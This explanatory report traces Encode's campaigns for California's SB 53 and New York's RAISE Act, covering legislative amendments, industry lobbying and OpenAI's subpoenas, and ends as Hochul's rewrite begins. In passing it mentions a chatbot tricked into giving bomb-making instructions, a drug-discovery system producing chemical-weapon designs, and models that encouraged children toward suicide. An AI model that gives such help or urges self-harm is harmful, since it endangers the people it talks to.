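# Encode's support for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

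## What is Encode, and why did it need a new bill after SB 1047?

Encode is a small American advocacy group that campaigns for laws on artificial intelligence (AI). In 2025 it supported two state laws regulating the companies that build the most powerful AI models: California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December. Both laws require those companies to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. In 2024 Encode had co-sponsored a more demanding California bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed but Newsom vetoed.

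### Origins, staff and funders

Sneha Revanur founded the group as Encode Justice in the summer of 2020, when she was 15. She told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the idea went back to a ProPublica investigation into an algorithm that American courts used to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. The algorithm was twice as likely to make that prediction wrongly about Black defendants as about white ones. A couple of years after reading the investigation, Revanur came across Proposition 25, a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with similar risk-assessment algorithms. She and other students phoned voters, wrote explanatory material and worked with community organisations, and the measure lost by about 13 points. Revanur describes this as the students' victory, which probably overstates their effect on the statewide vote. The campaign left her with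 a network that she put at about 900 school and college students in 30 countries.

The group first focused on facial recognition, surveillance, disinformation and lost jobs, and took up catastrophic risk later. In the early 2024 interview, Revanur cited a chatbot that users had tricked into giving bomb-making instructions, and a drug-discovery system that had produced designs for tens of thousands of lethal chemical weapons within hours. She said groups like hers were shifting towards such threats without dropping their older concerns.

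Sunny Gandhi was Encode's vice president of political affairs in 2024 and 2025 and now runs the organisation jointly with Adam Billen. Nathan Calvin is its general counsel. He worked on SB 1047 for a different co-sponsor and joined Encode in 2024, according to a San Francisco Standard article that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #15*.

Encode had three full-time employees in October 2025, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). Revanur was not one of them, because she was still in college. By August 2026, Encode's website listed ten people, including a director of California policy based in Sacramento.

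Encode lists its funders on the same page. They are individual donors and foundations, including the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Archewell Foundation, the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, the We Are Family Foundation, America's Promise Alliance, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. It doesn't list how much they gave. Encode says it takes no money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at top AI companies. OpenAI pressed it on this point in 2025.

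### Frontier models, thresholds and co-sponsors

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI system that takes a great deal of data and computing power to build. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) calls the most capable ones "frontier models"; its examples from March 2025 include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Laws need a more precise definition than "most capable", so legislators have mostly set thresholds for the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single arithmetic steps. The threshold in both SB 53 and the RAISE Act is 10^26 FLOPs. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, used the same figure, while the threshold in the European Union's AI Act is a tenth of that.

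A compute threshold is attractive largely because a developer can estimate how much compute a model will need before training starts, and so knows early whether the law will apply. But compute is a crude measure of danger. It doesn't reflect how widely people use a model or for what, and better algorithms keep getting more capability out of the same amount of compute.

"Co-sponsor" means different things in the two states. In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and a sponsor or co-sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs the bill and works on it with the author. Sponsors also testify. At a hearing on SB 53 that CalMatters transcribed, Billen spoke for the bill beside Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, who introduced herself as a co-sponsor. In New York, the sponsor is the legislator, which is why Encode writes on its website that it "formally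 sponsored" SB 53 and "helped pass" the RAISE Act.

### The campaign for SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Under the bill, developers of models with training costs above $100 million would have had to test whether the models could cause catastrophic harm, take reasonable care to prevent it, and keep the means to shut the models down. The state attorney general would have been able to hold them liable. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

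The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* lists SB 1047's co-sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (Calvin's employer at the time), Economic Security Action California and Encode Justice. Wiener had invited Encode to help build enough support to get the bill to the governor's desk, according to The Stanford Daily's *Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill* (2024). Encode constantly spoke for young people. Less predictably, it also helped coordinate a letter to Newsom from more than 120 entertainers, including Mark Ruffalo and Shonda Rhimes.

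Revanur also wrote an op-ed with Jason George, an actor who had helped negotiate the AI terms of his union's contract. They pointed to social media, whose harms the public understood only after the platforms were too entrenched to change. They added that AI companies had already promised at White House and Seoul summits to do much of the testing the bill would require, and were now resisting any penalty for breaking that promise.

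Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. More awkwardly for the bill's Democratic author, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto it, and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi issued her own statement against it. In August 2024, Encode's Gandhi responded to all nine Democrats by name in *Setting the Record Straight*. He told them that if they thought AI safety was a federal matter, they should legislate, since Congress can always override state law.

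Most of the letter answers the members' objections one by one. They had said that the science of testing was too immature to write into law. Gandhi replied that the bill required only "reasonable care", and that the leading laboratories had already voluntarily agreed to such tests. The members had also warned of harm to open-source developers, who release models for anyone to modify. Gandhi replied that responsibility would pass to anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying such a model, and that the shutdown duty covered only models still in the original developer's control. When the members warned that companies would leave the state, he answered that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based.

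The reply is convincing about companies leaving, because a developer would have gained nothing by moving its office. It is weaker about testing, because a company that volunteers to run tests has not agreed to let a court judge whether they were good enough, and the industry's objection was to the legal exposure. Gandhi also conceded that SB 1047 did nothing about deepfakes or misinformation, which the members wanted to deal with first, and said that Encode was working on those separately.

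He cited a poll in which 77% of likely California voters backed the bill. Opponents dismissed the surveys because they came from groups sympathetic to SB 1047. A sympathetic pollster and an opponent later designed a survey together to test the arguments against the bill. It still found 62% in favour, according to The Guardian's *Newsom vetoes landmark AI safety bill backed by Californians*, a commentary friendly to the bill.

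### The votes and the veto

Both houses of the legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which reproduces the bill's official history, shows the Senate passing it by 32 to 1 in May 2024, the Assembly by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approving the Assembly's amendments by 30 to 9 the next day. (The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gives the Assembly vote as 49 to 15.) Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, and 48 votes in the 80-seat Assembly fell six short, so the outcome depended on Newsom. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*) that the outcome on bills of this kind could depend on how persuasive the last caller was.

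Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards even to trivial functions, regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Finally, he objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

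In his veto message, Newsom also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not, and he wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted."

Supporters thought Newsom's reasons for the veto contradicted one another. Wiener said that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that his office could have raised these points while there was still time to amend it. In a line-by-line response to the veto message, Mowshowitz doubted that a bill that also covered smaller models would have had a better chance of a signature, since Newsom had recently voiced concern about a chilling effect on the industry. He also rejected regulating uses instead of models, arguing that a sufficiently capable general model can be put to any use once it is public, so only its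 developer can prevent the worst outcomes. His strongest point, which requires no guess about Newsom's motives, was that the veto was hard to reconcile with the governor's own statement about protocols, because the core of SB 1047 was a duty to write, publish and follow a safety plan.

Encode's public reaction was brief. Gandhi called the veto disappointing, said "we will not be stopped by it", and claimed the bill had energised young leaders across the country. Revanur told The Stanford Daily that the group had hoped for a different outcome, but that it had been exciting to see how many allies the campaign had found.

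### The governor's own experts

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three academics would help the state design its AI guardrails: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had argued publicly against SB 1047, partly because she thought its shutdown requirement would hurt students and academic researchers. Mowshowitz took Li's appointment as a sign that California would now regulate particular uses of AI rather than the development of powerful models.

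It did not turn out that way. The three led what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published a draft report in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and issued the final version on 17 June. Bommasani and colleagues wrote the report and focused on frontier models because that was how they understood the governor's request. They took no position on any bill. Several of their eight principles were very general, such as that policy should balance benefits against risks, but the principles also included four concrete proposals that mattered for what Encode and Wiener did next.

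- **Published safety practices.** Developers should disclose the risks they find in their models and what they do about them. In a 2024 index of major developers, the average score for openness about measures to reduce risk was 31%.
- **Testing before release.** They should also disclose how they and outside evaluators assessed a model before releasing it, including how much time and access the evaluators had and who paid them.
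- **Incident reporting.** Developers should have to report harmful events to the government, as airlines and vaccine makers do, starting from a narrow list of harms; users could report voluntarily.
- **Whistleblower protection.** Many existing protections cover only reports of lawbreaking. An employee who sees a company release a model in breach of its own safety policy may have seen nothing illegal, so the working group suggested that legislators consider covering more than violations of law.

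The working group also took up Newsom's demand for evidence, but defined evidence more broadly than his veto message had suggested. Bommasani and colleagues included modelling, simulation and historical comparison as well as harms that have already happened, since people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. They drew on the history of tobacco and oil companies that kept internal research from the public. They also reported that the case for concern had grown since the veto. Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and OpenAI had written that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

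The working group partly supported Newsom on thresholds. It advised against using training compute alone and thought compute might work best as a first filter to identify developers who deserved a closer look. It was also wary of thresholds based on a company's general size, since a small firm can build a very influential model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act still use both, with a compute threshold for the model and a revenue threshold for the heaviest duties.

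The draft report was very useful to supporters of SB 1047. Newsom had rejected their bill for lack of expert analysis, and now the experts he had chosen, including a prominent opponent of the bill, had recommended much of what was in it. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* described the similarity between the draft's principles and the vetoed bill as perhaps the draft's most surprising feature. Newsom could still veto another bill, but he could no longer object that the analysis hadn't been done, and calling the proposals unsound would have meant contradicting his own panel.

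Wiener said when he introduced SB 53 in February 2025 that he was "closely monitoring" the group's work, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. When he expanded the bill on 9 July, three weeks after the final report, Encode (2025) announced that the amendments would "codify" the working group's recommendations. Staff of a California State Assembly committee wrote that the bill "seeks to implement" them and that it was narrower than SB 1047. The staff's more careful wording is better, because principles this broad can support many different bills. For example, in September 2026 the Office of Senator McNerney presented SB 813, which sets up a voluntary scheme for independent evaluation of AI systems, as codifying a recommendation of the same panel. None of the eight principles called for SB 1047's shutdown requirement or its liability for catastrophe,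 so a bill that stayed close to the report would have to leave them out.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) said in its announcement that he had requested the expert report.

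## What did Encode do to pass SB 53?

Encode and Wiener began 2025 with the parts of SB 1047 that had drawn the least opposition. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis from April, describes a bill with two parts. One set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The other protected employees who reported a "critical risk" at any company that had trained a model using at least $100 million worth of computing power. The bill did not yet require safety plans or incident reports.

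Encode co-sponsored SB 53 with Economic Security California Action, which had also backed SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project, another advocacy group. In a joint letter to the committee, the co-sponsors and their allies wrote that engineers will probably be the first to know when an AI product is dangerous, but that their contracts may forbid them to tell anyone. They wanted to extend California's existing protection for employees who report lawbreaking to those who report catastrophic danger. They added that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal channels for such reports, so requiring them would mostly confirm existing practice.

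The committee received no letters of opposition and passed the bill 13–0. The full Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The senators had not yet seen any of the rules that made SB 53 controversial, so the vote is weak evidence that they supported those rules.

### The federal moratorium and the July expansion

Meanwhile, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI legislation as part of President Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill", which threatened both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Encode led five open letters against the ban in a month and a half, together representing more than 150 organisations and 850 parents. The US Senate then voted 99–1 to remove it, as Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* recounts. Encode calls its role "instrumental". It clearly organised a lot of the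 public opposition, but the 99–1 vote suggests that the ban lost support for other reasons too.

With the moratorium gone and the governor's working group finished, Wiener expanded SB 53 on 9 July. The new version required the largest developers to publish a safety and security protocol and a report on each new model, and to tell the Attorney General about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Encode's announcement that day included endorsements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two Turing Award winners who have warned about the risks of AI, and from several startup founders, among them Steve Newman, who co-founded the company whose product became Google Docs.

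A week later, Newman and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action testified for the bill before the Assembly's privacy committee. The CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), shows that Calvin, speaking for Encode, gave only his name and his support, because the committee allowed each side two main witnesses. Newman, who had sold companies to Google and Apple, told members that he had never seen a technology that its own builders understood so poorly.

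The committee's staff proposed toughening the bill by requiring developers to hire outside auditors every year, starting in 2030, to check whether they were following their own safety protocols. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that the delay would give an auditing industry time to grow. To spare startups, the committee also limited the bill to companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Wiener accepted both changes.

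Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce strongly objected to the audits. She said nobody understood the technology better than the developers, so a "cottage industry" of auditors would not make anyone safer. This objection is weakened by the fact that the auditors' main task was to check whether a company had done what it said it would do, rather than to judge the technology. She also pointed out that New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act without an audit requirement.

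Jacqui Irwin, an assembly member who had not voted for SB 1047, supported SB 53 that day but warned Wiener that she might not do so again. She wanted him to spend the next two months settling his differences with the opposition and making sure Newsom could sign the resulting bill. Wiener had already told the committee that, given the veto, he needed the administration's support.

### What changed between July and September

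Wiener amended the bill again on 5 September, so heavily that it had to go back to the privacy committee. In a second analysis under the same title, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes and wrote that they were meant to address opponents' concerns.

| | After the July hearing | After 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue line for the heaviest duties | $100 million | $500 million |
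| Developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue line | No reporting duties | A basic transparency report |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General | To the Office of Emergency Services |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
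| Contractors who report risks | Protected | Not protected |
| Updates to the definition of a covered developer | By the Attorney General, through regulation | By the legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |

Most of these changes favoured the companies, as did several smaller ones. In early July, the bill required developers to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). By September, they had to report it only if it led to death or injury. The bill also gained an exemption for false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. A few changes made the bill stricter. The September version lowered the threshold for catastrophic risk from harm to more than 100 people to harm to more than 50. It also required smaller frontier developers, which the July revenue threshold had excluded, to publish some information.

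Johnson's *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reported before the governor's decision that Encode had told CalMatters Newsom's office helped shape the final amendments. On 11 September, Adam Billen, then Encode's vice president of public policy, told the privacy committee that the last round of amendments resulted from negotiations with the administration and stakeholders. Wiener also told the hearing that he had worked "intensively" with both. Neither man said who had asked for which change, and the public documents don't show whether Encode resisted the removal of the audits.

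Billen also said the amendments brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations. This is true of the new duties for smaller developers, since the working group had warned that small companies can build influential models. It's hard to say the same of Wiener's removal of the audit requirement, since the committee's staff wrote that the requirement had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

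In the rest of his testimony, which CalMatters also transcribed, Billen said he had brought 20 high school and college students to Sacramento a couple of weeks earlier, and they had told legislators that AI seemed to be following the same path as unregulated social media. He also talked about broken promises, saying that many companies had publicly committed to basic testing and transparency and that SB 53 would be the first law to hold them to it. The committee passed the bill 12–1. The Assembly passed it the next day, by 45–7 according to the Senate's floor analysis.

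### What the companies wanted

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the amendments, and sent a lobbyist to the hearing to express its support. Anthropic (2025) would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. It contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Its main argument was that Anthropic and some of its rivals already published safety policies and detailed reports on their models, but without a law, competition might tempt any of them to disclose less to move faster.

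Anthropic's support was valuable to Encode because it made it harder to claim that no company could accept the bill, though Anthropic itself would have to change little. The company did ask for more in future, including greater detail about tests and a power for regulators to update the rules. The September amendments had just taken such a power away from the Attorney General.

Two trade associations, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed the bill outright. Three others, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless Wiener amended it further, though they thanked him for the changes he had made. In a joint letter, the three asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any fine, and called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also thought California's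 existing whistleblower laws were enough.

The associations first complained that the bill focused on large companies. They wrote that small developers could build dangerous models too, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also quoted the report by the governor's working group, which they had read correctly on this point. But in July they had objected that the bill would burden developers with detailed disclosures, and extending the full duties to small companies would have burdened many more developers. Wiener answered at the September hearing that he did not want to treat startups the same way as Google, Meta or OpenAI.

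Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked why the large platforms had not taken a position themselves. Wiener said he could not speak for them. OpenAI had written to Newsom a month earlier, asking California to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed up to an agreement with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models, or to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2025). According to PYMNTS, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, signed the letter and mentioned in it that OpenAI had just announced its intention to sign the European code. When it published the letter on 12 August, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

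There is a reasonable case for not making companies prove the same thing to several governments, but the arrangements OpenAI named did not require the same things as SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener's September press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, notes that companies make their European disclosures privately to a government agency, whereas SB 53 requires public ones. Under OpenAI's proposal, a company that had signed the code could therefore have satisfied California without telling Californians anything. Calvin called the proposal an attempt to gut the bill.

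The final text contains a much narrower version of what Lehane requested in his letter. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of compliance with SB 53, but only if the federal standard is at least as strict. Lehane later wrote that OpenAI had "worked to improve" SB 53 and that the final version offered a clearer path to harmonising state and federal standards. The provision partly supports his claim.

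Johnson listed OpenAI among the bill's opponents, but the committee's register of opponents did not include it, so whether OpenAI opposed the bill depends on what counts as opposition. A year later, its public position had changed. In August 2026, after cybersecurity incidents of its own, it asked California for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

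### The subpoenas

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served subpoenas on both Encode and Calvin personally in early August 2025, while the bill was still before the Assembly. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home on a Tuesday evening as Calvin and his wife sat down to dinner.

The subpoenas came out of a lawsuit between OpenAI and Elon Musk, a co-founder of the company who was challenging its plan to restructure as a for-profit business. Encode was not a party to the case, but it had filed an amicus brief supporting some of Musk's points. OpenAI accused Musk of harassing it and wanted to know whether he was behind its critics.

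Mowshowitz reproduces all nine document requests. Several concerned whether Musk had helped found Encode, given it money, or coordinated with it against OpenAI. Two of these also named Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and the Future of Life Institute, which Encode lists among its funders. In other, much broader requests, OpenAI asked for the name of every Encode funder, with dates and amounts, and for every document about OpenAI's governance. The seventh request covered all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

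Calvin described this publicly on 10 October, after the bill had become law. He told Goldman that he had waited because he did not want SB 53 to become a story about Encode fighting OpenAI. Lehane's remark about improving the bill had also provoked him. He said that Musk had never funded or spoken to Encode, and that OpenAI had used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate people trying to regulate it. He said he could have accepted a subpoena to Encode about Musk as a good-faith request, but he objected to the demand for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees while the legislature was debating a bill to protect whistleblowers.

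Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied the same day. He said that Encode had entered the lawsuit by choice and had not fully disclosed its funding, and that it was fair to ask why a safety group would side with Musk. He also said that subpoenas were routine in litigation, and that a demand for "all" documents was standard wording that lawyers on both sides would narrow. Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, and said its law firm's usual contractor had called Calvin beforehand to arrange delivery. OpenAI's attorney Ann O'Leary told reporters that the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held stakes in its competitors, according to The Decoder.

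Kwon's explanation covers the questions about Musk but not why OpenAI needed Encode's correspondence about a transparency bill. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against its restructuring, added that Encode's brief had already included information about its funding. He also named three other groups that had received subpoenas without filing anything in the Musk case. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). In August, a judge in the case said the court was reconsidering its permission for part of OpenAI's evidence-gathering after seeing its scope, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

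Page's comparison also complicates Calvin's version. The groups he named had all campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, and the subpoena to one of them, the Midas Project, did not mention SB 53. The restructuring may therefore have been the main target, with the bill included only because the lawyers asked for everything. The journalist Timothy Lee thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, though he was not sure that this was any better. The requests were clearly broad, but it is harder to prove that OpenAI intended to intimidate Encode over SB 53. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", but he did not accuse the company of intimidation.

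Encode refused to hand over any documents. Calvin said that OpenAI never answered Encode's formal objection. Kwon recalled that the lawyers' exchanges were civil, and that Calvin's side denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest. Kwon complained that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered, but said the matter was over because the period for gathering evidence had closed.

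### Two letters and a signature

Meanwhile, Encode kept gathering allies and chose different ones for different readers. On 7 August, Encode AI (2025) and 33 other signatories wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's appropriations committee. Many worked on AI safety, including Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project. The California Federation of Labor Unions, a district council of iron workers and several startups also signed.

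Wicks's committee was reviewing the bill's cost, so the signatories addressed that first. They wrote that CalCompute would cost nothing until the legislature funded it, and that a successful penalty would more than repay the state's spending on enforcement. They then matched four recommendations from the governor's working group to provisions of SB 53. By the time the Senate's floor analysis put the Department of Justice's costs at about $2 million a year after the first year, Wiener had cut the maximum fine to $1 million per violation, so a single fine would no longer cover a year of enforcement.

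Encode and Design It For Us wrote to Newsom on 24 September, when the finished bill was awaiting his decision, and 21 other groups signed the letter (Encode AI, 2025). Only six of the organisations, including Encode, had also signed in August. The unions, the startups and most of the safety researchers did not sign again. The new signatories included Mothers Against Media Addiction, ParentsTogether Action and Suicide Awareness Voices of Education.

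They argued that legislators had failed to act when social media was new, that a generation of young people had been harmed as a result, and that some of the same companies were now leading the race to build AI. With a law like SB 53, they wrote, whistleblowers such as Frances Haugen, who exposed Facebook's internal research, could have come forward years earlier. The comparison works as a general argument for transparency but describes the bill less well, because SB 53's whistleblower rules cover catastrophic risks and breaches of the act, and the harms Haugen reported would not obviously have qualified. At the September hearing, Dixon asked Wiener for the worst that the bill could prevent. Wiener brought up models that had tried to get children to kill themselves, but said that this "may or may not" fall within the bill's definitions.

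The second half of the September letter repeated the August text almost word for word, including a line about reporting incidents to the Attorney General that the amendments had made obsolete. Encode had changed the opening and the list of names. Governor Newsom's staff had helped negotiate the bill, so he hardly needed another account of his own experts' report, but a letter from parents' groups gave him a popular reason to sign. He signed it five days later, on 29 September 2025.

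## What did Encode do for the RAISE Act, and how did the bill change?

Assemblymember Alex Bores and state Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in New York's legislature. Bores had worked at Palantir and has a master's degree in machine learning, and Gounardes had already passed a law to protect children online. Encode supported the bill but had no formal role like its co-sponsorship of SB 53. It claims only to have "helped pass" the act, and writes in its biography of Billen that he helped "advance" it. These phrases could refer to months of meetings in Albany or to a few public statements.

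The clearest evidence of Encode's support is a statement Billen made on 12 June 2025, the day the bill passed. In *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, Andrews quotes him as saying that legislators had chosen to protect New Yorkers from AI harms "rather than waiting until they’re already here". Billen compared AI to social media, as Encode did in California. Encode's campaign against the federal moratorium also helped RAISE. That campaign may have been its larger contribution, and is much better documented publicly than its work in Albany.

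A coalition wrote in a letter of 17 November 2025 that RAISE would provide the protections legislators had failed to enact when social media was new. Encode had made a very similar argument in its September letter to Newsom, but many supporters of both bills made the same comparison, so the resemblance doesn't show that Encode wrote or signed the coalition letter. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, quotes the letter and says it was a co-signer, but doesn't name the others.

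The Tech Oversight Project and ParentsTogether organised another letter, which more than 150 New York parents sent to Governor Hochul on 12 December. ParentsTogether Action had signed Encode's September letter. The parents asked Hochul to sign the bill exactly as the legislature had passed it, and wrote that it would stop a company from releasing a model that encouraged minors to harm themselves (Tech Oversight Project, 2025). This claim was exaggerated, because the bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, and its sponsors were mainly concerned with weapons and automated crime.

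### The bill that the legislature passed

Bores said that he wrote the bill because AI companies had not kept the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Before introducing it, he showed the leading companies a draft in 2024 and another that December, and some of them engaged in detail. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores complained that California venture capital groups had declined to suggest edits at that stage and then spent money trying to defeat the bill.

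The bill became weaker before the legislature voted on it. An early draft required outside audits, required developers to write a safety protocol before they finished training a model, and protected whistleblowers, with penalties of $10,000 per employee for retaliation. None of this was in the version that passed, according to *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong that urged New Yorkers to defend what remained. The bill passed the Senate 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22, according to Longterm Wiki's *New York RAISE Act*.

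The bill applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. They had to publish a safety and security protocol, review it every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could seek fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The bill also forbade developers to release a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". SB 53 has no such rule, so a company that publishes a weak safety framework and follows it complies with the law. Under the New York bill, the attorney general could have challenged the release itself.

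The $100 million test mattered because some companies can train powerful models without selling anything. Transformer gives the example of AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, which has little or no revenue but may be training on a very large scale. The bill also covered distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The bill's supporters wanted to stop companies such as China's DeepSeek from escaping the rules this way.

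### The case against it

Opponents mainly objected that the bill held developers responsible for what other people did with their models, would end the release of open-source models in New York, and added to a patchwork of state laws.

Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, put the first of these to Hochul on behalf of NetChoice, a technology trade association. He wrote that nobody holds a carmaker liable when a driver speeds. The comparison doesn't fit RAISE very well, because the bill created no new right to sue over misuse and its fines were for breaches of the developer's own duties. Carmakers have such duties too, since they must meet safety standards however people drive.

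Hedger had a stronger argument when he complained that the bill relied on words like "unreasonable" and "appropriately", because a company facing a $30 million fine would want to know what they meant. Ranjit Singh of the research group Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", though he added that this is a common problem in law.

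The AI Alliance (2025), whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, argued that a duty to foresee and prevent misuse might amount to a ban on publishing open-source models, because developers can't control what people do with a model once anyone can download it. The bill covered only the largest developers, but the association said that startups build on those developers' free models and would lose them. This was probably the most serious objection to the release ban. It can also support the ban, because a developer that can't withdraw a dangerous model has more reason to check it before release.

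In a joint letter published by the R Street Institute (2025) in May, a group of associations asked why the bill exempted Empire AI, New York's own university research project, if powerful models were so dangerous. The question was awkward for the sponsors, but an unjustified exemption would be a reason to drop the exemption rather than the bill.

Bores and Gounardes agreed that one federal law would be better than a patchwork of state laws, but they did not expect Congress to pass one soon. Bores said "the optimal version is one that exists." In August, after Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had signed the European Union's code of practice, the sponsors argued in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (New York State Senate, 2025) that the companies had shown such rules were feasible. This answered the claim that nobody could comply, but not the complaint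 about duplication. That complaint became stronger in September, when California enacted a law with different thresholds and deadlines, and companies could now ask New York to copy it.

### The money, and the campaign against Bores

Labour groups, startups, investors and Geoffrey Hinton supported RAISE, as did 84% of New Yorkers in one poll. Bores and Wayne Spence, who leads a union of public employees, argued for the bill in the Buffalo News in *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI* (2025). The opponents had more money. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025.

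Most of this went to lobbying firms. In one contract, J Strategies promised to recruit people to "champion responsible AI" and to organise petitions and social media campaigns. The network also spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against RAISE, and these ads appeared more than 6 million times. Some of its Facebook ads gave readers a form letter to send to the governor. Alphabet and Meta focused their own state lobbying on bills like RAISE, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Gounardes said he had not seen such intense lobbying since his social media bill two years earlier.

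Bores was also running for Congress, which gave the bill's opponents another way to pressure him. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), made him its first named target. Its funders included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In December, while Hochul was considering the bill, the group began running ads in Bores's district that said RAISE would "crush jobs" and fail to keep people safe.

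The primary was still months away, so some people thought the ads were partly aimed at Hochul. Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, quotes an anonymous source whose "gut reaction" was that the super PAC had scared her. Hochul also had financial support from Bores, who had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for her campaign. Her spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions. Another, simpler explanation for what she did next is that California had just passed a law the industry could accept.

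### How Hochul rewrote the bill

A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature passes agreed changes, called chapter amendments, the following year. This gives the governor a great deal of power over a finished bill, because its sponsors must accept the governor's terms or risk a veto. Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any other governor. Estimates range from one in seven to one in three of her bills.

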